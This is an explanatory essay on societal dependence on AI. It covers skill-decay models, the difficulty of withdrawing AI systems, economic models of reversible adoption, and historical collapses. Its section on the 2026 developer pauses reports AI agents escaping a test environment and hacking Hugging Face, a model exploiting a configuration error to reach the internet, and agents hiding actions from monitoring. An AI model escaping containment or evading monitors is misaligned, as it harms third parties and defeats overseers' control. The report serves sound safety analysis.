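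That number depends heavily on the starting point. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their work. With $g$ and $q$ both at 0.5, as in the simulations, delegation starts to rise immediately for any $K$ above 0.7. But if people start at 0.95 and delegate 2% of their work, skill stays near 1 for every $K$ below 1 when there is no random variation, according to the paper's supplement. A profession of near-masters would therefore be much safer than one of good practitioners. Park and colleagues accept that the threshold is a hypothesis derived from the model and is not established by existing evidence.

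The paper also explains that calculators did no great harm because they replace only a narrow range of tasks, whereas AI could replace most tasks. This argument is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the published model, because neither equation contains a term for the range of tasks.

### What should be visible by now

Park and colleagues estimate $K$ as the ratio of an AI model's score to human experts' score on four benchmarks, including medical and law exams. Their estimate is 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023, just above the threshold, 0.94 for GPT-4o in 2024, and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in 2025. If these values are right, human skill has been heading toward collapse for more than three years.

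The paper doesn't specify how long a time step lasts in its simulations, so it's unclear whether anyone should have noticed the collapse yet. If a step is a week, 200 steps take just under four years, and doctors should have lost much of their unaided skill by now, since GPT-4 already scored a full 1.00 on the medical exam. If a step is a year, the collapse would take generations, and it would be too early to tell.

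Delegation at least should be rising steeply, because in the model it must rise before skill can fall. But most of the American surveys suggest that firms still use AI only lightly. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that exam scores measure $K$ poorly. An AI model that passes a medical exam still can't run a ward, and Park and colleagues treat their values as upper bounds. This is only somewhat reassuring, because AI models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.1.

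The forgetting rates are no more reliable. To estimate $b$ for each profession, the paper takes a single observed decline and calculates the steady rate that would produce it, so any decline would fit perfectly. The rate for the Turkish students is 0.047 per session, although they were failing to learn something new rather than forgetting. For the pilots, the paper treats a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of skill and spreads it over 240 months. But a pilot who narrowly fails a test has not lost all their skill, and those who pass may have lost some.

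For the Polish doctors, the decay rate is 0.02 per week. If it continued, their detection rate would fall from 28.4% to about 10% within a year. Okumura and colleagues found no decline over three years, so even if the Polish result is real, it can't be the start of a steady decline for doctors in general.

### Practice and failures in the model

With $K$ at 0.9 and an AI that never fails, average skill in the simulation falls to 0.127. If the AI is unavailable a quarter of the time, average skill settles at 0.346, 2.7 times as high, because people have to do the work themselves whenever it fails. This suggests that more reliable systems are more dangerous to depend on, because their users lose more skill.

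Planned practice has much the same effect. In a slightly different simulation, which included occasional AI failures, skill ended at 0.159 with no practice requirement and at 0.305 when people had to do a fifth of their tasks without AI. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability, and say that such a rule would preserve the majority of human skill. The 92% is correct, but the baseline is very low, and people who started at 0.8 would still end with less than a third of full competence. Only the strictest rule they tested, which required people to do two tasks in five without AI, kept skill above one half.

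In the model, people can also use the time they save to learn something else. If there are two skills and AI is good at only one, total skill can rise slightly when people put all their spare time into the other. This is the hopeful case in the letter by van de Sande and colleagues. But if the AI becomes good at both, both skills collapse.

### How long recovery takes

The most alarming claim in *The enrichment paradox* is that a society that delegates for a decade would need "centuries of sustained AI-free practice to recover". The equation itself can test this. If people stop delegating altogether, $D$ is 0 and the forgetting term disappears, which leaves

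$$\frac{dH}{dt} = a(H+e)(1-H).$$

The time needed to climb from a skill of $H_0$ to a skill of $H_1$ is then

$$T = \frac{1}{a(1+e)} \ln\frac{(H_1+e)(1-H_0)}{(H_0+e)(1-H_1)}.$$

Recovering from no skill to one half takes about $4.6/a$ when $e$ is 0.01, because the fraction inside the logarithm is 102 and its logarithm is about 4.6. With the simulation's value of 0.05 for $a$, that is 92 time units. The paper's supplement gives about 2,000, apparently because it uses the very slow initial pace of learning throughout. Elsewhere the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8, which matches the formula if people start at 0.01 instead of zero.

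The recovery time of centuries comes from a different estimate of $a$. Park and colleagues fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022 in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and estimated $a$ at 0.013. If the unit is years, recovery from zero to one half takes about 350 years, with a range of about 120 to 570 years based on the confidence interval for $a$.

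But this value can't describe how fast people learn. In the fitted model, the average score in 2003 corresponds to a skill of 0.64. At the pace this value implies, a child starting with no mathematics would need nearly 400 years to reach that level. The pupils tested had reached it by age 15, so they must have learned at least 26 times as fast. At their pace, a society could go from no skill to a skill of one half in about 13 years, roughly the length of an education.

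The fit used internet adoption as its measure of delegation, but teenagers who use the internet aren't necessarily using it to do their algebra. Each round of PISA also tests new pupils, so a falling average doesn't show that anyone forgot what they had learned. Schools may have taught less, or taught it worse. The model matches the data closely ($R^2$ of 0.946), but a rule that kept each country near its starting score would probably match well too, because countries differ far more from one another than from their own past scores.

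The same fit also undermines the claim about a decade. At its forgetting rate of 0.004, people would lose about 4% of their skill over ten years of complete delegation and need about eight years to regain it. Skill would take a thousand years to fall from 0.64 to nearly nothing (0.01). A decade of delegation followed by centuries of recovery therefore requires fast forgetting from one set of data and slow learning from another. The paper sets $a$ at 1 for its estimates on doctors and pilots. If the same value applied to recovery, doctors would go from zero to one half in under five weeks, which is no more believable.

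If learning does speed up with skill, the equation implies that keeping even a little of a skill makes relearning much faster. Whatever the true learning rate, people who have kept a skill of 0.305 by practising on a fifth of their tasks would reach 0.5 in about half the time needed by those who have fallen to 0.159.

There are almost no real data on whether lost skills return. The Norwegian doctors performed at their old level after losing their AI, but their skills may never have declined. Nobody appears to have followed experts who stopped doing a task for ten years and then had to resume it because an AI system was no longer available.

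### When the people who knew how have left

An organisation can lose a skill even if none of its staff forget anything, because people retire. Suppose the benefits office has 60 staff who can assess claims by hand, with careers of 30 years, so that two retire every year. It introduces an AI system, dismisses nobody and stops hiring assessors. After ten years it has 40 people who know the work, after twenty years it has 20, and after thirty it has none. A survey of layoffs would not show this loss, so the hiring cuts in the New York Fed's survey are worth watching.

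Rebuilding takes longer the later it starts. Suppose each assessor can train two people at a time and training takes two years (both numbers are illustrative). If the office loses its AI system after 20 years, its 20 assessors can train 40 others, and it will be close to full strength in two years. If the loss comes after 28 years, only four assessors are left. With training and retirements both continuing, the office would have 8 trained people after two years, 24 after four and 72 after six. If the loss comes in year 31, nobody is left to train others. Even two years is far longer than most claimants could wait.

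The idea that learning requires existing skill makes more sense for an institution than for a single person. A beginner can learn from a teacher, but an office with no teachers has to find some elsewhere. In the model, $e$ stands for everything outside the staff that could help them relearn, such as manuals, retired colleagues or another office that still does the work by hand. Park and colleagues set $e$ at 0.25 for individuals, who usually remember something, and at 0.01 for an institution that has lost a skill. They suggest keeping it above 0.10 with training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships.

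Documents can preserve only part of a skill. Some know-how is tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to write it down. For example, an experienced benefits assessor may sense that a payslip looks wrong before working out why. Documents also go out of date. After twenty years of changes to the benefit rules, the old manual would lead to wrong decisions, and the current rules might exist in usable form only inside the AI system. Someone would have to devise a new way of assessing claims by hand before anyone could teach it.

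Junior staff are affected first, because AI systems tend to take over the simple cases on which beginners learn. An office might sensibly keep its experts for the hard claims and leave the rest to the system, but then nobody would be learning to replace them. The problem would go unnoticed for years because the experts would be as good as ever. The simulations by Park and colleagues include a version of this, in which 2% of the population is replaced at each step and newcomers arrive with the average skill of those already there. As the average falls, so does the starting level of each new group. When they instead gave every newcomer a skill of 0.5, as a good school system might, skill still declined, but more slowly.

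Hiring juniors is not enough if they spend their training accepting the system's answers. The Turkish students and the novice engineers both did worse when they used AI this way. The less experienced Norwegian doctors kept their skills, but each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so they had learned the basics some other way. That may explain the different results, although no study has yet compared people who learned a profession entirely with AI to people who learned it without AI.

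An office that has lost one AI system may still have others that could teach its staff. The tutoring chatbot in Turkey prepared students for the test about as well as textbooks did, so an AI tutor that knew the current rules might replace some of the missing teachers and shorten the recovery. If a government had withdrawn all AI systems, the office would have to rely on its retired staff and whatever they had written down.

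## Why withdrawal gets harder as use spreads

The managers of an office that has lost all its claims assessors still have the authority to switch off its AI system, and the supplier would close the account on request. But the managers will probably leave the system running, because nobody could handle the claims that arrived the next morning. In their October 2026 paper, Sienicki and Sienicki describe how an organisation can have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system and still find stopping very difficult because it has no workable alternative.

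In their account, an off switch works when people can spot a danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and interrupt those parts without creating a greater hazard. Dependence makes interruption hazardous. They list factors that decide whether people can intervene, including how far important functions depend on the system and how much independent fallback capacity exists, but they don't measure these factors or give a formula for combining them. They expect retained expertise and rehearsed fallbacks to make stopping less disruptive, so they don't regard the outcome as inevitable. The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested how strong the pressure to keep using the system becomes, or how soon.

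### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a new technology, but they can't yet see what harm it will do. By the time they see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The benefits office that stops hiring assessors faces this dilemma. After one year with its AI system, it still has nearly all its assessors and could return to manual work in days, but it has only a year of results to judge the system by. After twenty years, it knows a lot about the system's mistakes, but most of its assessors have retired.

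*Radical Optionality*, which argues that governments should now build up their capacity to regulate AI, applies the dilemma to lawmakers. Acting early may stifle useful work or lock in badly designed rules, but lawmakers who wait may no longer be able to change much. Earlier technologies took decades to get from a breakthrough to widespread use, whereas AI capabilities advance within months, so lawmakers have less time between acting too early and acting too late.

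The speed at which AI models improve matters less for some kinds of dependence than for others. If staff leave a benefits office only as they retire, it will empty slowly regardless of that speed, but dismissals could empty it in a month.

### What it is worth to keep the choice open

Economists can calculate the value of being able to reverse a decision. Suppose a society can adopt a technology that brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but has a 20% chance of also causing a harm of 70 in the second. If the society adopts it immediately, it will know at the start of the second period whether the harm is coming.

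If it can stop at that point, it collects 10 in the first period and has an 80% chance of another 10, for an expected total of 18. If it can't stop, it collects both benefits but faces a 20% chance of losing 70, for an expected total of 6. Being able to stop is therefore worth 12.

The society could instead wait for one period and give up the first period's 10. If the harm would become known without use, for example through laboratory tests, the society adopts the technology only if it is safe, and waiting is worth 8. If only use reveals the harm, the society learns nothing by waiting. Adopting in the second period would then lose 4 on average, so the society is better off never adopting, and waiting is worth nothing.

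| | The harm becomes known anyway | Only use reveals the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, able to stop | 18 | 18 |
| Adopt now, unable to stop | 6 | 6 |
| Wait one period | 8 | 0 |

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the value of waiting, using the development of wild land as their example. When nobody can undo a decision and better information is coming, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits understates that value. Here, someone who ignored what the society might learn would compare 6 with 0 and adopt at once. With that learning included, waiting is worth 8, which makes it the better choice.

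With the same numbers, the society should adopt the technology at once if it can stop using it later, or if it can discover the harm only through use. Waiting makes sense only if people can't easily give up the technology and can discover the harm without using it.

### How people find out about a harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, developed a fuller version of the case for waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. At some unknown date a disaster may reveal that the new technology does more harm than good. Each sector that uses it then has some probability of being unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology only if

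$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left(\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right).$$

The left side is what the sector gains now, its output with the new technology minus its output with the old. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. $\mu\lambda$ is the current chance of a disaster per year, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket adds up the old output that a stuck sector would forgo and the net damage it would keep causing, which is $\delta Q_N$ a year minus the output. The forgone output grows at rate $g_O$ and the net damage at rate $g_N$, and society discounts the future at rate $\rho$.

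If every sector can switch back, $\eta$ is 0 and so is the right side. Each sector should then adopt the new technology as soon as it is more productive, however likely the disaster is, because the only reason to delay in this model is the risk of being unable to switch back.

Suppose the old technology produces 100 a year and doesn't improve, while the new one produces 110 but would do damage of 150 a year after a disaster. The sector has an even chance of getting stuck, and the discount rate is 5%. If the new technology improves by 2% a year, the sector should adopt it only if the chance of a disaster is below 0.6% a year. If it improves by 4% a year, the limit falls to 0.33%, because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities.

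As time passes without a disaster, people have reason to think one is less likely, so Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) conclude that adoption should typically start slowly and speed up later. They suggest that schools might be unable to give up ChatGPT even after it became clear that it harmed learning. Students who used an ordinary chatbot in the Turkish experiment showed roughly this kind of harm.

Their model depends on the assumption, made mostly for simplicity, that the date of the disaster is unrelated to how many sectors use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption. In its two-period model, a harmful technology does damage from the start, and the chance that anyone notices in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

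With a benefit of 10, a damage of 70 and a 20% chance of harm, full adoption loses 4 on average in the first period. But it settles whether the technology is harmful. A society that can stop then expects 8 in the second period, so it comes out 4 ahead and should accept the early loss in order to learn. In general, with $p$ for the chance of harm, $b$ for the benefit, $d$ for the damage and $\beta$ for the weight on the second period, adopting is worthwhile if

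$$p < \frac{(1+\beta)\,b}{d+\beta b}.$$

With these numbers and no discounting, the limit is 25%. (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which doesn't follow from his own payoffs and would put the limit at 33%.)

In this model, if the society can't reverse adoption, a 20% chance of harm is enough to make any adoption a mistake. At 10%, the best choice is to adopt at three quarters of full scale in the first period, which is worth about 6.4, against 6 for full adoption and 3 for waiting. At that scale, most harms would still be discovered, and a quarter of the economy would not be stuck with them.

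Both models are theoretical, and which one fits AI depends on the harm. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from testing that its unreleased model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Loss of skill, by contrast, shows up only after people have used a system for a while, and researchers still disagree about whether the Polish doctors lost any skill.

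Dependence is the hardest case because using a system reveals it but also removes the people who could take the work back. Neither model includes this process. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a sector's chance of getting stuck stays the same however long it has used the technology, and Gans treats adoption as either fully reversible or completely irreversible. An office whose assessors retire one by one moves gradually from the first row of the table to the second, usually without anyone deciding that it should.

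### Who pays for stopping

The figure of 18 in the table holds only if somebody stops using the technology once the harm appears. Suppose a firm runs the technology and collects the benefit of 10, while most of the harm of 70 falls on other people. If the firm bears less than 10 of the harm, it makes more money by continuing. Society then gets 6 instead of 18, even though the off switch works.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt too quickly for the same reason. Their example is a social media company that profits from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. The government could correct this by taxing each sector according to the harm, but a single tax for all sectors generally could not. Where sector taxes aren't practical, they suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

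Competition makes stopping more expensive still. If a firm that stops alone also loses customers worth 15 to its rivals, it will carry on unless it bears at least 25 of the harm. If all the rivals stopped on the same day, none would lose those customers, and some would be glad to stop. Each of these firms might truthfully say that it would stop if the others did, yet keep its system running. The people who bear the rest of the harm could press the government to order all the firms to stop, but they may have less bargaining power if the economy no longer needs their work.

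### How use builds on itself

Even without rivals, stopping tends to get harder as use spreads. In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur analysed technologies with increasing returns to adoption, which become more attractive with each new user. When two such technologies compete, a few early choices can give one a permanent lead, even if the other would have served everyone better in the long run.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, apply this idea to the division of work between people and AI. In their model, tasks go to whichever person, institution or AI system has the highest score:

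$$U = \frac{q}{c} + km,$$

where $q$ is the quality of its work, $c$ is the cost, $m$ is how well the surrounding work fits it, and $k$ is the weight of that fit. The more tasks an AI system handles, the more $m$ rises, because managers redesign forms and software around its output and cut the staff who used to handle exceptions. Quality rises with use as well, since the developer has more data to learn from.

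Suppose an AI system and a team of assessors both start with a score of 1, and the system gets all the work. Neither side's quality or cost changes, but each year of use adds 0.1 to the system's score through better fit. After ten years its score is 2, so the assessors would have to become twice as good for the money to win the work back.

Shu and Wei expect organisations to lose control of AI systems in small steps. Managers first let a system make recommendations, then carry out low-risk actions, then use more tools, then handle exceptions. Each step saves a noticeable amount of time but gives up too little control for anyone to object.

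This describes a familiar kind of office life, but the model adds little evidence for it. Shu and Wei assume that use improves the fit and that work follows the score, which leads almost directly to their conclusion that work concentrates in one place. In the equations, $m$ can never fall, but a real office can reorganise. They accept that the model still needs calibrating in particular industries, and propose measurements that could test it, such as how often staff override an AI system's decisions.

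The Pentagon's replacement of Claude, which some staff deliberately delayed, suggests that a determined organisation can overcome the accumulated advantage. But the work went to other AI models, and an order to return it to people would have been a much harder test of Shu and Wei's model.

Shu and Wei also offer a theorem about how to keep people in charge. Its rules bar AI systems from making decisions that are very hard to reverse and from directly controlling critical resources such as weapons or large computing clusters. The rules also limit how fast AI systems can expand their own powers without outside approval. Shu and Wei argue that under these rules, the most powerful decision-maker will always be a human institution.

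The proof has a gap, because limiting how fast a system gains power doesn't limit how much it can eventually have. More important for withdrawal, a system could obey all the rules and still be impossible to give up. A benefits system, for example, controls no weapons and can't expand itself, and officials can reverse any of its decisions on appeal, but an office with no assessors left still depends on it.

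### Users who want a model back

Users can also make a withdrawal harder. Many people liked OpenAI's GPT-4o for its warm and flattering manner. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. After strong protests, it brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some subscribers had said they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

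On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that it had used the feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The percentage may understate the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers but appears to have counted all users.

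*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported, a few days before the deadline, that some users were trying to recreate the model themselves. This time OpenAI went ahead. Its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February but remained available through the API, the interface that lets other software use OpenAI's models. Products built on GPT-4o could therefore keep running, and a determined user with some technical skill could still reach it. On 11 March OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT too, so anyone who had chosen it as a replacement had to move again after less than four weeks.

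Protests by GPT-4o's users delayed its withdrawal by about six months and led OpenAI to make the replacement more congenial. OpenAI then withdrew GPT-4o once nearly everyone had moved to the replacement. The users mainly complained about losing something they liked, which is far from depending on it. A hospital that relied on a model and no longer had triage nurses would have better grounds for objecting, and a government ministry would have more influence.

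### Leaded petrol and CFCs

Governments have ended the use of harmful technologies that were far more widespread than any AI model is now. Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking. Public-health scientists warned about lead poisoning within a few years, so the harm was apparent early, and the Collingridge dilemma explains only part of the delay in ending its use.

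The American phase-out of leaded petrol began in the 1970s, when carmakers started fitting catalytic converters to reduce pollution. Lead ruins a catalytic converter, so new cars needed unleaded petrol, which refiners could make by refining it further or using other additives. Filling stations sold both kinds for years while the old cars wore out. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Many small piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded fuel because it has proved harder to replace.

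CFCs are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Scientists warned in 1974 that they could damage the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production, and rich countries had ended nearly all of it by 1996. Refrigerator manufacturers switched to other gases, but asthma inhalers stayed exempt for years longer because their makers had no replacement ready.

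Substitutes were important in both cases, and the earlier example shows why. A firm that gains 10 from a harmful technology will keep using it if it bears less than 10 of the harm. If the firm can switch to a substitute worth 8, it gives up only 2 by stopping, so it will continue only if it bears less than 2. The Montreal Protocol also dealt with the cost of stopping while others continued. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and a fund later helped poorer countries pay for the switch.

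But people kept driving and refrigerating their food, using substitutes that did the same job. The two cases therefore give reason for optimism about replacing a harmful AI model with a safer one, but almost no evidence about doing without AI. A substitute can also bring its own problems. Many of the gases that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well. Ending production also left CFCs inside old refrigerators and insulation, much as deleting a download page leaves existing copies of an open-weight model in use.

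### The developers' pauses of 2026

OpenAI provided the strongest recent evidence that a company will stop something valuable while its rivals carry on. In July 2026, its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume.

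OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and it restarted that run ten days later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never paused parts of its development over safety before, and that work on customer products continued throughout.

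OpenAI said that its new security measures had been very costly and had delayed its research. It estimated that monitoring would increase the computing needed for monitored work by about 20%. Anthropic had announced that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public, and Axios noted that the disagreement could put them on different release schedules. But Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that companies and countries should start building tools to coordinate their pace, which would reduce the disadvantage of slowing down first.

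OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October. OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October. Its statement concerns training and internal use, so customers appear to have kept their existing models.

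These pauses count against the view that competition always prevents a company from stopping. But they lasted only days or weeks, and mostly delayed models that nobody outside the company was using yet. No hospital or tax office lost a system it relied on. The closest case to a withdrawal was inside OpenAI, where models that could use tools became unavailable for some research work.

One of the new rules may make it easier to stop work in the future. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Work can then stop without anyone proving that the danger is real, which helps when everyone involved would prefer to continue.

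OpenAI relies on AI for much of this protection. Automated investigators examine what its models do, and before ending the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. They found several, and OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses. It expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A company in that position could not switch off all its models without losing most of its protection. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

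## What past societies fell back on when they collapsed

A society that no longer dares to switch off its AI systems could still lose them, for instance in a war or through a fault that no supplier can repair. When earlier societies lost their governments, markets and cities, many people survived by growing their own food. Luke Kemp, who studies extreme risks at the University of Cambridge, thinks most people today could not. The Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime* reports his view that people in the past relied little on states for services and could easily go back to farming or to hunting and gathering. He says that most people now have specialised jobs and depend on global infrastructure, so they will fall if it does.

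### The rungless ladder

In a chapter title in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp calls modern society a "rungless ladder". Wismayer explains in *Humanity's Endgame* that the higher we go, the greater the fall. A rung here is a fallback, an older way of producing food or running a town that people can return to when the newer way fails. A society loses the rung when it no longer has the people, tools or land that the older way needs.

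Kemp defines societal collapse as a breakdown of government, economy and population together that is fairly quick and lasts a long time. Such collapses are rare, and most past states, which lasted 326 years on average, ended without one. Withdrawing AI systems wouldn't itself be a collapse in this sense, but it might start one if enough essential services failed together.

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the American anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers and specialists, and that after a while each addition costs more and achieves less. In his view, collapse is a rapid return to a simpler way of life, and it can make sense for the people involved. For example, a farmer who pays heavy taxes for an army that no longer protects him loses little when the state collapses.

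Complexity and its returns are hard to measure, so Tainter's theory is hard to test. It also doesn't settle whether the simpler society can keep as many people alive. Kemp estimates that a European hunter-gatherer in the ice age used about 4,000 calories of energy a day, for food, heating and everything else, while the average European now uses about 230,000. Much of that goes to comfort or waste, but some of it is used to grow food. Kemp doesn't recommend going back to hunting and gathering, and told Wismayer that doing so would take several planet Earths.

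### Farmers, tools and neighbours

Two collapses show what people once fell back on. Roman rule in Britain ended around 410. Kemp imagines a woman born there in 360, who could have grown up in a prosperous market town with coins, soldiers and bathhouses. If she lived to sixty, she would have died in a country with no currency or large towns. In the southern Maya lowlands, in and around what is now northern Guatemala, kings stopped putting up dated monuments during the ninth and early tenth centuries, and people left most of the great cities.

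Most people in the Roman Empire and among the Maya already knew how to grow food. Kemp estimates that about 90% of the Roman Empire's people were rural farmers, even at its height. If everyone else had moved to the countryside, there would have been nine farmers to take in and teach each newcomer. Nobody has an equally good figure for the Maya, but most households grew maize, beans and squash, and many city dwellers had gardens.

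Tools were more of a problem in Britain. Farmers could build houses and ploughs from local timber, but under Roman rule they had bought their pots from large workshops, which closed early in the fifth century. In many places, people stopped using wheel-made pots, and smiths seem to have relied heavily on scrap iron from abandoned Roman sites. Maya farmers had less to lose, because they worked with stone axes and digging sticks and had neither metal tools nor draught animals. Much of the stone was local, although obsidian, a volcanic glass used for blades, came from the highlands by trade.

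Britain had perhaps two to four million people, so land was fairly plentiful. The Maya lowlands were much more crowded. The city of Tikal had no river and relied on reservoirs of rainwater to get through a dry season of several months. Those reservoirs needed organised maintenance, and droughts struck repeatedly in the ninth century. Even a family that knew how to grow maize might have had to leave for lack of water.

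Many of these families probably moved. Chichén Itzá and other northern cities flourished while the southern ones emptied, and some communities survived around the southern lakes. Britain also had neighbours who had kept skills it had lost. When the abbot Benedict Biscop built a monastery at Monkwearmouth in the 670s, he had to send to Gaul, roughly modern France, for window-glass makers. According to the monk Bede, who grew up there, they then taught the English. The skill returned after about 250 years, and only because it had survived elsewhere.

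Farming survived in both Britain and the Maya region because nearly everyone did it. Window glass disappeared from Britain because only a few specialists had made it, for customers who could no longer pay. Maya kings stopped putting up monuments, but scribes elsewhere went on writing books until the Spanish conquest. A skill held by few people can therefore last if some of them live outside the affected area.

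### Whether people were better off

People who could fall back on farming may still have suffered, and historians disagree about how much. Kemp argues that collapse was often good for ordinary people, because most states took a great deal from them and gave little back. He attributes the gloomier view partly to the evidence, because palaces and inscriptions last, and they come from the rich, who had the most to lose.

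Kemp's best example is the end of Egypt's Old Kingdom, around 2100 BCE. Ankhtifi, a provincial governor, claimed in his tomb that all of Upper Egypt was dying of hunger and that people were eating their children. Kemp opened a 2019 essay with this inscription, according to *Civilisational collapse has a bright past* (2019), a notice from his research centre, CSER. In his later book, Kemp finds signs of a drought and more conflict, but little evidence of mass starvation or cannibalism. Ordinary people's tombs became richer and more common. Ankhtifi also had a reason to exaggerate, since his tomb presents him as the region's saviour.

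The modern example is Somalia, whose government collapsed in 1991. Kemp reports that ten years later deaths in childbirth had fallen by 30%, infant mortality by 24% and extreme poverty by almost 20%. By most measures, Somalia had also improved relative to Kenya, Djibouti and Ethiopia. School enrolment and adult literacy fell, which Kemp attributes mainly to Western donors withdrawing their aid. But comparing the start and end of the decade leaves out the famine of 1991–92, which killed about 200,000 people. Somalia could also import medicine and other goods from a world economy that was still working, so its experience is weak evidence about a collapse that affects everyone.

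Much of the argument about Rome rests on skeletons. Childhood hunger and illness stunt growth, so archaeologists use adult height as a rough measure of health. According to Wismayer, people under the late Western Empire were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued. On the podcast The Great Simplification, Kemp said that after the empire fell, people were taller and had fewer holes in their teeth and less bone damage. He attributed this to labour becoming scarcer and therefore better paid, people eating more meat and other animal protein, and the end of the empire's extreme inequality.

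The bones are weaker evidence than this suggests. The eight-centimetre figure comes from comparing Romans' actual heights with a projected trend, and nobody knows whether that trend would have continued. The taller people are also those who survived or were born later. If half a village dies and the rest inherit its land, the next generation may grow taller, but that does not show the collapse was good for the village. Kemp acknowledged this problem on the podcast, calling it the "survivor effect".

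In 2019, the historian Willem Jongman and two colleagues confirmed with more data that Romans became less healthy as the population grew and healthier as it fell. But diet and other measures of material well-being moved in the opposite direction. They concluded that crowding and trade had spread disease. If so, the Romans were shorter despite eating better. Burial customs may also distort the figures. Wealthy Romans were more likely to cremate their dead, while later Christians of all classes buried theirs, so the Roman skeletons may come disproportionately from the poor. Jongman and his colleagues thought this effect was too small to explain the pattern, though a rich Roman probably ate better than a peasant of any period. In Britain, immigration from northern Europe could also have changed average height without anyone becoming healthier.

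In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins disputed the cheerful view of Rome's collapse by pointing to ordinary goods. Under Rome, even fairly poor households had well-made pots, and some farm buildings had tiled roofs. After the empire fell, these became scarce across much of the West, and cattle got smaller. In Britain, he argued, the economy became simpler than it had been before the Romans arrived, because people had come to rely on specialists and lost the older local skills.

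This is probably the closest historical parallel to dependence on AI, because the workshops had worked well and their success had removed the alternative. The argument is indirect, since nobody recorded how many villagers could still make a decent pot in 400. It also concerns comfort more than survival, because a family without a potter can eat from a wooden bowl.

Ruined towns also don't show how many people died. By Kemp's figures, the population of the city of Rome fell from around a million to 30,000, but the missing 970,000 could have died early, moved away or never been born. Kemp notes that people who return to the land become nearly invisible to archaeologists. Surveys often find settlements by collecting broken pottery, so they can miss a village whose people switched to wooden bowls.

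Pollen preserved in lakes and bogs can show whether people kept working the land after a collapse, because abandoned fields turn into forest. In much of lowland Britain, the land stayed largely open after Roman rule, so people were still farming or grazing it. In parts of the southern Maya lowlands, the forest came back, so the countryside had emptied as well as the cities. The pollen can't show how many of those people died and how many moved north.

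Kemp and Ward-Perkins could both be right, because the same events that ruined a potter may have helped a slave on an estate. The most important number for assessing fallbacks is how many people died before a simpler economy could support the survivors. Nobody knows that number for Britain or the Maya.

### What industrialisation had already removed

Rich countries lost the option of falling back on farming well before they had AI. Around 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now. The share is about 1% in Britain, roughly a quarter worldwide, and about half in sub-Saharan Africa. If one worker in fifty farms, each farmer would have 49 other workers to teach, whereas Kemp's Roman newcomer had nine farmers to teach him. Many modern farmers can also run a combine harvester but have never harvested by hand.

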